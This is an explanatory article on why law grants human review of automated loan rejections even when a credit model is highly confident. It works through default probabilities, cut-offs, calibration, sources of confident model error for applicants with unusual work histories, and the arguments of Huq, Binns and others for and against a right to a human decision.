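# Human review of confident automated loan rejections: why it is required and what the rules demand

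## How an automated loan rejection is made and what the model's confidence means

In a human review of an automated loan rejection, a person with the power to change the decision reconsiders it. Many lenders now leave the first decision on a consumer loan to a statistical model, which uses an applicant's records to estimate how likely that applicant is to fail to repay. Some laws entitle rejected applicants to a human review even when the lender's system assigned a very high confidence to the rejection. Judging such a rule requires knowing what that confidence measures, which is narrower than most applicants would suppose.

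Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, report that when US fair lending law took shape some fifty years ago, borrowers typically applied in person at a bank, where a loan officer had discretion over approval and price. On the American online platform that they audited, software approves and prices unsecured personal loans with no human involved. Another US company, the lending marketplace Upstart, reports in its *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, that 91% of its loans were fully automated in the second quarter of 2026, when it originated 558,014 loans. That share excludes a revolving credit line, and for car and home loans it covers the process only up to approval. It also counts only loans that went ahead, so it gives no rate for automated rejections. Both companies lend online and built their business on automation, so banks with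 branches probably automate less.

### From application to decision

The running example in what follows is invented, including its numbers. A freelance stage technician applies online for a loan of 10,000 euros. Over six years he has worked under eleven short contracts, with an eighteen-month gap while he cared for a parent. His yearly income has been steady apart from the gap.

The lender's system first collects data from the application form (income, housing, work and the purpose of the loan) and from the applicant's credit file, a credit bureau's record of past borrowing and repayment. *CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes an academic prototype of such a system, built on the records of the US online lender Lending Club. Its model uses eighteen inputs, including annual income, the ratio of debt to income, recent missed payments and employment length. Coots and colleagues write that commercial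 models often draw on thousands of variables.

Some lenders also look at bank accounts. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how a model can reduce twelve months of transactions to a few measures, such as average income, how much it fluctuates, how often the account is overdrawn and what usually remains after essential spending. The article argues that such data could help a self-employed worker whose monthly income is uneven but who keeps a reserve and meets every payment. A lender without this data has less information about the applicant. A field for employment length, for example, can hold a number of months but not the technician's reason for the gap.

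Fixed eligibility rules usually come next. A lender may require a minimum age, residence in the country, or the absence of a current insolvency, and an applicant who fails one of these rules is rejected without any estimate of risk. The technician meets all of them.

The technician's data then go to the model. Its developers trained it on past loans with known outcomes, so that it captures which combinations of values were associated with default. Tiwari's data contain 1,345,310 loans, about 20% of which ended in default. For a new applicant, the model estimates a default probability, which is the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. The technician's default probability is 30%.

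In the last step, the system compares the applicant's default probability with the lender's cut-off for rejection, which here is 11.8%. An applicant below the cut-off normally gets the loan. Many lenders also refer doubtful cases to a human before issuing a decision. This lender's system gives 97% confidence that the technician's true risk is above the cut-off, so the lender does not consider his case doubtful and the system rejects him automatically.

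### Where the cut-off comes from

Lending decisions work badly with a cut-off of 50%, which rejects only applicants who are predicted to be more likely than not to default. Few applicants are that risky, and a borrower who defaults costs the lender much more than one who repays brings in. *Improving a Credit Scoring Model by Incorporating Bank Statement Derived Features* (2016) reports that with a 50% cut-off, most of the methods it compared classified nearly all the bad risks as good ones.

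Suppose the 10,000 euro loan earns the lender 800 euros if the borrower repays and loses it 6,000 euros if not. With a default probability of p, the expected result of lending is

800 × (1 − p) − 6,000 × p

and this is positive only while p is below 800/6,800, or 11.8%. For any loan with a gain G and a loss L, the break-even point is G/(G + L). The technician's 30% is far beyond it. Lending to a hundred people like him would earn 56,000 euros from the seventy who repay and lose 180,000 on the thirty who do not, an average loss of 1,240 euros per loan.

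The literature expresses this trade-off in several ways. *Forecasting Probability of Default for Consumer Loan Management with Gaussian Mixture Models* (2020) states the rule as a minimum probability of repayment, which would be 88.2% on these figures. *Bounds for rating override rates* (2012) calculates the loss as the principal times the share lost in a default (here 10,000 euros and 60%), and adds that the interest should at least cover the expected loss. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) counts the profit a lender forgoes by rejecting a good payer, then adjusts it for the profit or loss from lending the same money to another customer.

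A lender on these terms has to be selective. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe with a twelve-month default rate of 15.2%. At that rate, a lender that accepted everyone would lose an average of about 234 euros on the 10,000 euro loan in the example and would go out of business.

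But the cut-off depends on the lender's prices as well as on its applicants. If the loan earned 2,000 euros instead of 800, the cut-off would rise to 25%. The lender would have to earn about 2,570 euros from the technician to break even, assuming the higher price did not make him more likely to default. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited does set a higher target return when the expected loss is higher. Tiwari's prototype uses a cut-off of 23%, which would be the break-even point for a lender whose gain on a good loan is about 30% of its loss on a bad one.

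### Default probability, distance and confidence

The technician's file now contains three figures that are easy to mix up.

| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Default probability | 30% | Of a hundred applicants with this record, how many would fail to repay? |
| Distance from the cut-off | 18.2 percentage points | How far does the estimate lie above the lender's limit? |
| Confidence | 97% | How likely is it that the true risk is above the limit? |

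"True risk" is the default rate the lender would see if it lent to a very large number of people with the same record. Nobody can observe this rate, so the 30% is an estimate and may be off. Confidence is the system's estimate of whether that figure could be off by enough to matter.

A common way to obtain such a figure is to train many versions of the model, each on a slightly different sample of the past loans, and measure how far they disagree. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, uses the versions' average as the prediction and their variance as the measure of the uncertainty in the model's estimate. For the technician, the versions average 30%, and 97 out of 100 give a figure above the 11.8% cutoff. If their estimates follow a bell curve, the standard deviation is about 9.7 percentage points, and about a third of the versions put his risk below 20% or above 40%. The estimate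 of his risk can therefore be quite uncertain even when the system reports very high confidence that it is above the cutoff.

The model's confidence in a rejection also doesn't measure how far the applicant's risk is above the cut-off. Suppose a second applicant, with a long and ordinary record, has a default probability of 14%. That is only 2.2 points above the cut-off and less than half the technician's risk, but if the versions of the model differ by no more than about 1.2 points, the confidence is again 97%. The lender can also change the technician's confidence figure without learning anything about him. If it charged more for the loan, so that the cut-off rose to 25%, the same spread of estimates would give a confidence of only about 70%.

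Part of the confusion arises because "confidence" in machine learning often means the predicted probability itself. Hoarau uses the word that way when describing the standard calibration measure. In that sense, the model's confidence that the technician will default is 30%. Here, the word always has the narrower meaning given in the table.

Hoarau distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty behind these figures. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is in the outcome itself, because people may lose work or fall ill, and no amount of data would remove it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. A model can have very little epistemic uncertainty and a great deal of aleatoric uncertainty, in which case it gives the odds of repayment with high confidence, but whether the applicant will repay remains highly uncertain.

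### Why a confident rejection is no forecast of default

At a default probability of 30%, seven in ten applicants like the technician would repay. The lender still rejects him because one default costs it as much as seven and a half good loans bring in. The 97% refers to that judgement about cost. A letter telling him that the system was "97% sure" would be true in the lender's sense, but he would almost certainly misread it.

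Real loan data show the same pattern. Lending Club had made all the loans in Tiwari's data, so the outcomes are known even for borrowers whom the new model would have rejected. In the test year, 2018, 15.75% of the loans defaulted. Tiwari's reported accuracy and F1 score (which combines the share of defaulters a model catches with the share of its default predictions that are correct) imply that only about 26% of the loans above the 23% cut-off defaulted, so roughly three in four of those borrowers repaid. Because they had already passed Lending Club's own screening, the share who repaid might well be lower among all applicants.

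The model's accuracy was 65.44%, lower than the 84.25% that approving everyone would have achieved. A lender may accept more errors overall when choosing a cut-off because it loses more money on a loan that defaults than on rejecting someone who would have repaid. The applicants who are wrongly rejected bear the consequences of that choice.

*Credit Scores* (2024) compares a conventional credit score with a new model, looking at borrowers in the "subprime" band, the industry's label for high risk. Among borrowers whom the score rated subprime but the model rated "near prime", a safer band, 17% defaulted. Among borrowers whom the model itself rated subprime, 48% defaulted, so slightly more than half did not.

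### Calibration

This arithmetic assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its predicted default rates match the observed ones. For example, of all the applicants to whom the model gives a 30% chance of default, 30% default. In Hoarau's notation, a model h is calibrated if P(Y = 1 | h(X) = p) = p for every value of p, where X is the applicant's data and Y = 1 stands for default.

To check whether predicted probabilities match actual default rates, an analyst sorts past loans into bins by predicted probability and finds the gap between the average prediction and the actual default rate in each bin. The average of these gaps, with more weight for the fuller bins, is the expected calibration error. In Tiwari's test it was 0.286 for the raw model, an average gap of almost 29 percentage points, which would make the probabilities useless against a cut-off of 11.8%. A likely cause is that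 training gave extra weight to defaults because they were rarer, which tends to push every estimate upward. A standard correction reduced the error to 0.059, but a gap of six points is still about half of the 0 to 11.8% range in which the example lender would approve a loan. Default rates also fell from 23.12% in 2017 to 15.75% in 2018, and a model fitted to a worse year will tend to overstate risk in a better one.

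A good ranking does not make up for poor calibration. *The Gini-Bayes Connection* (2026) points out that two models can rank borrowers identically but assign them different probabilities, and that the Gini coefficient, a common measure of ranking quality in credit scoring, cannot detect the difference. If a model doubled its risk estimate for every borrower, the ranking would not change, but the lender would reject people with a true risk of 6%, on whom it would have made money.

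Calibration also does not guarantee that the figure is right for a particular person. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) notes that a model can match the overall default rate and still be miscalibrated within subgroups, and people with unusual employment histories may form one. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) points out more generally that these checks compare groups of predictions with outcomes and do not test the probability for each case. The technician will either repay or default, and neither result would prove the 30% right or wrong. His probability also depends on what the lender knows. *An Information-Geometric Framework for Bayesian Credit Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes the probability of default as a summary of the bank's information, not an objective trait of the borrower. If the lender learned that the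 same two theatres had hired him repeatedly, the figure could change even though his circumstances had not.

The 97% has to be checked separately because ordinary calibration, as Hoarau shows, tests the average prediction, not the stated uncertainty. Suppose half of the applicants with a default probability of 30% have long, ordinary records, and all versions of the model give similar estimates for them. The other half have thin or odd records, and their estimates vary widely between versions. If the first half default at a rate of 50% and the second at 10%, the model is perfectly calibrated at 30%, but the lender is wrong to reject anyone in the second half. Hoarau's stricter test would reveal this because it checks applicants with the same spread of estimates separately. However, it still tests groups, and it needs enough past cases of each kind. If all versions of a model were trained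 on the same few freelancers, they can give similar estimates that are all wrong, and the confidence figure then measures little more than how similar the estimates are.

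## Why a model can be confidently wrong about unusual employment histories

The stage technician may belong to a subgroup that a calibrated model misjudges. Suppose the example lender's model gives 1,000 applicants a default probability of 30%. Of these, 950 have ordinary work records and default at a rate of 31%. The other 50, including the technician, have unusual employment histories and default at a rate of 11%. If the lender approved all 1,000, it could expect 294.5 defaults in the large group and 5.5 in the small one, or 300 in total. That is exactly 30%, so the model is calibrated at this score. But the small group's default rate is below the 11.8% cut-off, so the lender should have approved those 50 applicants.

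The confidence figure could pass a similar check. If the system reports 97% confidence for all 1,000 applicants, about 970 should have a true risk above the cut-off, and 950 do. The system is wrong about all of the other 50, but an error of two percentage points would probably not worry anyone at the lender.

The lender also has little financial reason to look for the mistake. At a default rate of 11%, it would earn an average of only 52 euros per loan, so rejecting all 50 applicants costs it about 2,600 euros. It could test the model by lending to them, but if the predicted 30% default rate were right, it would lose 62,000 euros on those loans.

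Five causes can lead to errors like this, and several can affect the same application.

### Too few similar borrowers

The lender may have very few past borrowers like the technician. *Probabilistic Scoring Lists for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) recommends reporting an interval instead of a single probability, because an estimate based on fewer cases is less certain. If 3 of 10 similar borrowers defaulted, the estimate is 30%, but a standard 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If 300 of 1,000 defaulted, the estimate is still 30%, but the interval is 27% to 33%. The lender can reasonably rule out a true risk below 11.8% only in the second case.

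With ten comparable cases, the system should report low confidence, but it may not because of how the model groups borrowers. Many credit models consist of decision trees, which sort people with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have been in their job for less than six months. Suppose the technician's current contract began four months ago. The trees group him with everyone else who recently started a job. Most of them are employees, and some had just lost their previous job. The lender has thousands of such borrowers, so nearly all versions of the model put the group's default rate above the cut-off, and the system reports 97% confidence. That confidence may be justified for recently hired employees, but the data contain almost no evidence that it is justified for a freelancer who starts a new contract every few months.

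An applicant's data may also fall outside the range seen in past borrowers. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) points out that tree-based models cannot extrapolate beyond the range of their training data. Such an applicant gets the estimate for the group at the edge of that range. Logistic regression, the traditional method in credit scoring, extends the trend instead. If past borrowers had employment gaps of up to six months, and default rates rose with each month, it would keep adding risk through all eighteen months of the technician's gap. Neither estimate is based on evidence about people who spent that long caring for a parent.

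*Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Scores* (2025) describes a method that gives a wider range of possible outcomes where training data are sparse. The method could help with the eighteen-month gap if the lender records gaps. It would do little about the four-month-old contract, which looks ordinary in the data.

Models of this kind of data can also be underconfident, meaning that their predicted probabilities are too close to 50%. *AdapTable* (2024) reports that four types of neural network were consistently underconfident on several datasets, including one on home-equity credit. With a cut-off of 11.8%, underconfidence does not protect applicants, because someone with a true risk of 8% can be given an estimate closer to 50% and above the cut-off.

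Research on widening access to credit can lack data on the people it is meant to help. In *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, Zhao and Cochran (2025) tested US underwriting models for FinRegLab, a nonprofit research organisation. They acknowledge that their models are less well calibrated for consumers with little or no credit history because their data included few such people.

### Inputs that misdescribe the applicant

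More data on similar borrowers would not help if the technician's own inputs are misleading. His application lists 4 months in his current job, although he has worked for about 54 of the past 72 months. Every version of the model receives the same 4, so the error does not show up in the confidence figure.

Income causes a similar problem. Suppose he earns 30,000 euros a year but received only 1,000 euros in the month before he applied. A lender that multiplies the latest month by twelve records an income of 12,000 euros. If his loan instalments are 300 euros a month, they appear to take up 30% of his income, when the real share is 12%. After a good month, the same method would overstate his income and could lead the lender to approve a loan it later regrets. In Experian's *Survey* of 503 gig workers (freelancers and contractors who work by the project or task) in May 2026, nearly three in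 four reported income swings of 25% or more.

Sometimes the information is missing. In the loan data behind *JevRisk* (2026), a risk-scoring system built on a language model, 31% of applicants had no recorded occupation. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which analyses Lending Club applications, fills gaps in numerical fields with the median and adds a marker for the missing value. This is common, but the marker groups together everyone who left the field empty, whatever their reason.

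JevRisk also uses the language model to assess whether an applicant's occupation and income type "in themselves" make difficulty with repayment likely. For the technician, that question can lead the model to judge freelancers in general. A separate question covers the applicant as a whole and includes a summary of past credit.

Better inputs can help, though the average gain may be small. Zhao and Cochran added bank account data to a traditional model based on credit bureau records. At a strict cut-off of 3%, this raised the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points from 65.18%. Switching to machine learning without the account data raised it by 2.5 points, and doing both raised it by 3. Zhao and Cochran believe the account data would have made more difference if their sample had included more people with short credit histories, but say they cannot be certain.

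### Missing outcomes for rejected applicants

A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes this as the *selective labels problem*, in which the training data contain outcomes only for people approved by an earlier decision. *Hidden Tails* uses 390,644 Lending Club applications from 2012. The company made 53,367 of these loans, of which 8,644 ended in default. It rejected the other 337,277 applications, or 86%, and nobody knows how many of those applicants would have repaid.

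This makes it very hard for the lender to discover its mistake about the technician. Its records show a default when it wrongly approves someone, but no sign of the error when it wrongly rejects him, so its next model will be trained on no more evidence about freelancers than this one was.

A model that lacks repayment outcomes for rejected applicants can be too lenient on average and still too strict with a group the lender has hardly ever accepted. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, a model trained only on accepted applicants gave more optimistic scores than one trained on everybody. They also had real data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applications at random. Among these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the normal way, so most of its ordinary rejections were probably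 right.

Lenders try to fill in the missing outcomes with *reject inference*. The simplest method counts every rejected applicant as a defaulter. Another counts only those whose default probability, as predicted by the existing model, is above a chosen threshold. If that threshold is the lender's cut-off for rejection, either method would record the technician as a defaulter in the training data, although he never had a loan. The next model is then trained on one more freelancer labelled as a defaulter, and its confidence can rise without any new evidence.

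Kozodoi and colleagues tested nine correction methods on Monedo's randomly approved loans. They measured ranking quality by the AUC, the chance that a model rates a random defaulter as riskier than a random good payer (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect). A model trained without rejected applicants scored 0.798. Counting them all as defaulters reduced the score to 0.668, and the best method scored only 0.817.

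The best method first discards the rejected applicants most similar to accepted ones, who add little, and those least similar, for whom the model's guesses are least reliable. This filtering produced the largest part of the gain. It makes sense for improving accuracy, but it probably removes people like the technician. Kozodoi and colleagues argue that being unusual does not in itself show whether a person would repay. They therefore disagree with an earlier study that treated outliers among rejected applicants as good risks whom the lender had turned away by accident.

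*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more pessimistic about reject inference. It re-examines 9,780 applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 and recorded 169 defaults. It concludes that the data do not identify what the method is supposed to correct, so different assumptions about the rejected applicants can fit the same records. Settling the matter would require new evidence, such as results from loans approved at random, which lenders seldom want to pay for.

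Lenders can at least test their models more accurately. At Monedo, an evaluation based only on accepted customers misjudged the model's AUC by about 0.12. A method that took rejected applicants into account reduced the error to about 0.01. Kozodoi and colleagues consider this a much more promising use of the data than reject inference.

### Noisier credit files

Some credit files are less informative about a person's risk than others. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this with US credit bureau records for 50 million people. Because rejected mortgage applicants had no mortgage repayments to observe, they checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, within two years. A widely used credit score predicted default less well for some groups. Its AUC was 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter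 of incomes than for the rest, and 7% lower for ethnic minorities than for other applicants. The AUC also differed greatly by the number of accounts on file. It was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen.

Noise can turn a good applicant into a rejected one even if the lender uses its information correctly. In Blattner and Nelson's model of a lender, the best estimate is a weighted average. With a single source of information, it is

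estimate = w × (what the file indicates) + (1 − w) × (the group's average)

where w is smaller for a noisier file. The calculation uses the logarithm of the odds of default. Suppose another freelancer's file indicates a risk of 8%, and the average for comparable applicants is 15%. If w is 0.9, the estimate is 8.5% and the lender approves the loan. If w is 0.3, the estimate is 12.5% and the lender rejects it. The same effect benefits a poor payer with a thin file, who looks safer than a full record would suggest.

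The 12.5% estimate may be quite accurate for applicants with that thin file as a group, and high confidence in it may be justified. But the lender still turns away the applicants who would have repaid, and it could identify them only with information from outside the file.

A better model would not solve this. When Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, or gave smaller groups more weight, the gap in accuracy hardly changed. About half of the gap arose because low-income and minority applicants more often had few accounts, past defaults or only one type of loan in their credit files. The rest was concentrated among people with no recorded default, and Blattner and Nelson suggest that volatile incomes may make a first default harder to predict. That could apply to freelancers too, although the study does not compare people by type of work.

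By one estimate, equally precise credit scores would reduce the gaps in mortgage approval rates by up to half. But thin credit files tend to stay thin, because rejected applicants have no loan to repay.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can be equally accurate overall and still give different answers about the same person. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, explain that this is normal when prediction is imperfect, because as long as one model makes errors, another can make just as many errors about different people. Developers choose how to prepare the data, what type of model to use and what to optimise, and each choice can change an individual's outcome.

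The example lender could have measured job stability by months in the current job or by months worked in the past six years. For most employees the two would lead to similar estimates, so the resulting models might be equally accurate. But the first gives the technician a default probability of 30%, while the second, which counts his 54 months of work, might give him 10%. All the versions of the model behind the 97% confidence use the first measure, so that figure doesn't reflect this disagreement. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that developers deliberately train alternative models, record how much their predictions differ for each person, and involve humans where the predictions conflict.

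It is unclear how often similarly accurate models disagree about loan applicants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) studied models that predict violent reoffending. It found that at least one model performing within 1% of the best model disagreed with it about 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of Caucasians. These are worst-case figures, since a single disagreeing model is enough for a person to be counted. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the overlap between good models' predictions matters more than the number of such models, and that the problem may be much less severe than worst-case figures suggest.

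Scott (2026), in *Mortgage arrears risk among UK first-time buyers*, a research note for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, compared two models on the same households. Their average errors were similar, with Brier scores (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) of 0.0137 and 0.0143, but one ranked households by risk much better, with an AUC of 0.75 against 0.675. A lender that looked only at average error could have chosen either model, and the choice would have changed many households' places in the ranking.

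### Errors across groups at real lenders

Coots and colleagues looked for group-specific errors at the US platform they audited. Their main data covered 79,251 three-year loans made in 2019, including all the inputs the lender's model used. They also had data on 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, including some that were rejected. Since US lenders generally may not ask for race or gender on such loans, the platform estimated both, mainly from applicants' names.

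The audit compares the returns on loans to different groups. If a lender estimates risk accurately and prices its loans accordingly, those returns should be similar. A higher return from one group suggests that the lender overestimated that group's risk and charged it too much. Loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

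The lender withheld its own risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same inputs. The model was well calibrated for men and for White, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it slightly overestimated women's default risk and clearly underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Actual interest rates showed the same pattern, since at any given rate women defaulted less often than men, and Black borrowers more often than White borrowers. Adding race and gender to the model removed the errors. Approval rates would then have risen by 1.5 percentage points for women and fallen by 3 points for Black borrowers, but US law does not allow lenders to use race or gender.

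Like the 50 applicants in the example, the women in this audit were less risky than the model estimated. The results for Black borrowers show that such errors can also favour a disadvantaged group. However, the profit test covers only the pricing of loans that went ahead, so it cannot show how many applicants were wrongly rejected. The audit also does not compare people by type of work.

In Alcarva's study of a Southern European lender, a simple model approved applicants who would have repaid 16.5 percentage points less often if they belonged to a marginalised ethnic and socio-economic group. A neural network was more accurate overall, raising the AUC from 0.734 to 0.792, but it lowered the group's approval rate from 67% to 58% of the other applicants' rate. Reweighting the training data raised that figure to 85% and lowered the AUC by only 0.011. Blattner and Nelson found that reweighting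 did not make predictions for disadvantaged groups more precise. The two findings are compatible, because a lender can approve more people from a group without getting better at predicting which of them will repay.

### When the extra risk is real

People with irregular incomes have more trouble getting credit. Mortgage Solutions' *Self-employed mortgage applicants have a third fewer lenders to choose from* (2026) reports that self-employed applicants on a UK mortgage platform had an average of 12 eligible lenders, compared with 19 for employees, and were about 42% more likely to be rejected by every lender. These figures do not show whether the lenders were wrong.

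A Canadian survey suggests that some people with unusual employment histories may be reliable borrowers. The credit bureau TransUnion (2026) reports that most gig workers in its survey meet their payments without difficulty. According to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Nearly half of Canada's gig workers are denied credit despite prime scores*, 68% of gig workers had a credit rating of "prime" or better, close to the 73% of the general population with credit. Yet 44% said their variable income had led to questions or a rejection, and 24% could not provide standard documents such as payslips. However, 63% of those surveyed use gig work to supplement a full-time job, so they are probably safer borrowers than people who live on short contracts alone.

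Arrears data are less favourable to the self-employed. Scott followed about 3.1 million UK households that had bought their first home, of which 2.4% fell behind by two or more payments. In any half-year, self-employed borrowers were 24% more likely to fall into arrears for the first time than otherwise similar employees. Scott suggests that volatile income, unobserved differences between borrowers or lenders' lack of information might explain this, but warns that the association does not establish a cause. The gap is wider in older figures from Australia's central bank, the RBA. Its *Loan-level determinants*, which covers 2009 to 2014, reports mortgage arrears rates of 1.13% for the self-employed and 0.32% for wage earners. Both sources cover only people who had obtained a mortgage, and rejected applicants may well have been riskier.

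If the UK figure also applied to the example lender's loans, it would matter mainly near the cut-off. An employee with a default probability of 10% would get the loan, while an otherwise identical freelancer, at 12.4%, would be rejected, and rightly so. But self-employment alone could not explain the technician's 30%, because an otherwise identical employee would have a default probability of about 24% and would also be rejected. The Australian ratio is large enough to turn a risk of 8.5% into 30%, but it is not adjusted for income, loan size or other differences that a credit model already takes into account. Neither source has separate figures for people with eleven short contracts and a long gap in six years.

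## Why the law asks for a human even when the model is confident

The technician would have the same legal rights if the system had been 60% confident in the rejection instead of 97%. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives fully automated credit scoring as an example. Brazil's data protection law has a similar test. Both tests depend on how the lender reached the decision and what it means for the applicant.

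Lawmakers could have limited human review to borderline cases. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers a rule under which people whose score is slightly above the cut-off may appeal to a human and people far above it may not. At the example lender, the applicant with a default probability of 14% could then appeal, but the technician, at 30%, could not. Such a rule would save reviewers a great deal of time, so the law needs good reasons for giving the technician a review anyway.

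### The arguments for a human decision

One reason is that the confidence figure comes from the system whose decision the applicant disputes. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an uncertainty warning conveys only the model's estimate of its uncertainty, and that developers rarely check calibration, let alone calibration within groups. The example lender's system reported 97% confidence for all 50 freelancers it had wrongly rejected, so an exemption for confident rejections would deny them all a review.

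Lawmakers would also have to define confidence. Sargeant and colleagues measure uncertainty by entropy, which for a default probability p is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 0 when the model is sure of the outcome and 1 when p is 50%. The technician scores 0.88, which is rather uncertain, and the applicant at 14% scores 0.58, although the system is 97% confident in both rejections. Someone exactly at the 11.8% cut-off scores only 0.52, even though no decision could be closer. A lender that was free to choose the measure could therefore largely choose who gets a review. But this argument only supports some independent check, which might be an outside audit or a second model with different inputs instead of human review.

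The applicant may also know things that aren't in the file. Huq retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. The technician, too, could explain the gap in his record and show how much he has worked.

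Huq replies that new facts help only if the decision-maker is free to use them. An applicant below the lender's minimum age gains nothing by explaining the circumstances, because the rule allows no exceptions. Default risk is a more open question, so the technician's facts could matter. But the lender might not need a human to consider them. It could correct his work record and run a model that counts all his months of work. The case for a human is stronger for facts that don't fit in any field on the form, such as the reason for the gap.

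Some people also want a person to answer for the decision. This is probably the weakest of the arguments, because the lender is responsible whether a human or a model decides. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, repeat a warning from medical research about the "moral crumple zone", where the people closest to a system take the blame for failures they could not see. A reviewer with two minutes per file and no access to the model could be blamed in the same way, whereas one with time and authority can explain the decision to the applicant and change it.

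The argument for human review that relies least on accuracy is individual justice, the idea that each case deserves to be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide this. A default probability generalises by design, because it describes a group.

Huq doubts that humans judge so differently from machines. A loan officer who distrusts freelancers is also generalising, often from fewer cases. Huq sees no obvious objection to using evidence about groups to make predictions, and he adds that a machine can also receive information about the individual. He is probably right that nobody can predict repayment without some generalisation, but a reviewer can still ask whether the model compared the technician with the right people.

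If people are owed individual judgement, it also matters who receives it. Binns (2019) notes in *Explaining algorithms and automation*, a set of slides for lawyers, that an automated first stage can determine the type and quality of human judgement a person gets, even where a human takes every final decision. If a lender had people review only the doubtful cases, its model's output would determine who received individual justice.

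In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) start from due process, the legal principle that people should have a fair procedure when a decision seriously affects them. They argue that the United States should give individuals a right to contest AI decisions, and loans are among their examples. Such a right could consist of precise rules or general standards, and could focus on procedure or on the substance of the decision. A thirty-day deadline for a reply would be a precise procedural rule, while a right not to be rejected on unreasonable grounds would be a substantive standard. Kaminski and Urban want this right in addition to regulation of whole systems, so their proposal allows for both human review and better models.

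### The case for better machine decisions

Huq examines the main justifications for a right to a human decision and concludes that none supports it in general. His article is about state decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, but much of the reasoning applies to lenders.

Huq's main objection is that reviewers add errors of their own. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines, a simple kind of algorithm, no longer binding on judges. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions. Huq also cites two studies in which probation officers made risk assessments less accurate by overriding them. Credit may be different, but there too, review improves accuracy only if reviewers correct more errors than they add.

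Suppose all 1,000 applicants with a default probability of 30% ask for a review. The reviewer correctly approves 40 of the 50 freelancers but mistakenly approves 57 (6%) of the other 950. Wrong decisions rise from 50 to 67. The lender earns about 2,100 euros on the 40 correct approvals and loses about 75,000 euros on the 57 mistaken ones.

The result depends heavily on who requests a review. If the 50 freelancers and only 100 of the others do, the same reviewer makes 6 bad approvals, and total wrong decisions fall to 16. The lender still loses about 5,800 euros. Huq doubts that the people with good cases will be the ones who appeal. He expects wealth, knowledge and social class to be better predictors of who appeals, and he warns that reviewers cannot easily tell true stories from false ones, so he rejects even a narrow right to appeal for people just above the cut-off.

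Reviews also cost money. An approved freelancer in the example earns the lender 52 euros on average, so a review that costs more than that loses money even if the reviewer never makes a mistake. The lender must either accept the loss or pass it on to other borrowers through higher prices.

Human review can also add delay and inconsistency. Sargeant and colleagues describe a system that withholds its uncertain predictions, so that a loan officer has to decide those cases unaided. Applicants from groups with little data would have their cases sent to an officer more often, wait longer and depend more on which officer they got. Delay is a weaker objection to review after a rejection, because the applicant has already been refused and can choose whether to wait.

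Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to describe a tool that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the industry's usual performance standards. If a model leaves out something important, he would rather fix it for everyone than make individual exceptions, which could delay the fix.

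This argument is good where somebody can find the flaw and has a reason to fix it. The example lender has neither advantage, because it gets no repayment data on the people it rejects and loses little by its mistake. Reviews could help. A reviewer who keeps seeing the same misleading employment field can report it, and each loan granted after a review gives the lender a repayment record it would otherwise lack. Huq himself accepts that individual reviews might help to diagnose wider problems. He also considers machine decisions inappropriate where historical data are insufficient, and the data on people like the technician may well be.

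Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue more generally in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations. They object to the view that humans decide so badly that machines must be an improvement. Huq agrees that machines are unsuited to questions with an ethical component. Predicting default is mostly an empirical task, but whether a lender should penalize an applicant for having cared for a parent is partly a moral question.

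### What people say about employees and automated systems

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 people in the United States for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*. Each person judged one of four situations, chosen at random. In the mortgage version, 72.5% found it at least somewhat acceptable for an employee to assess the risk of default, and 46.2% said the same of an automated system. The gap was similar for hiring. There was almost no gap for medical insurance (49% and 48%), so people do not seem to prefer humans for every important decision.

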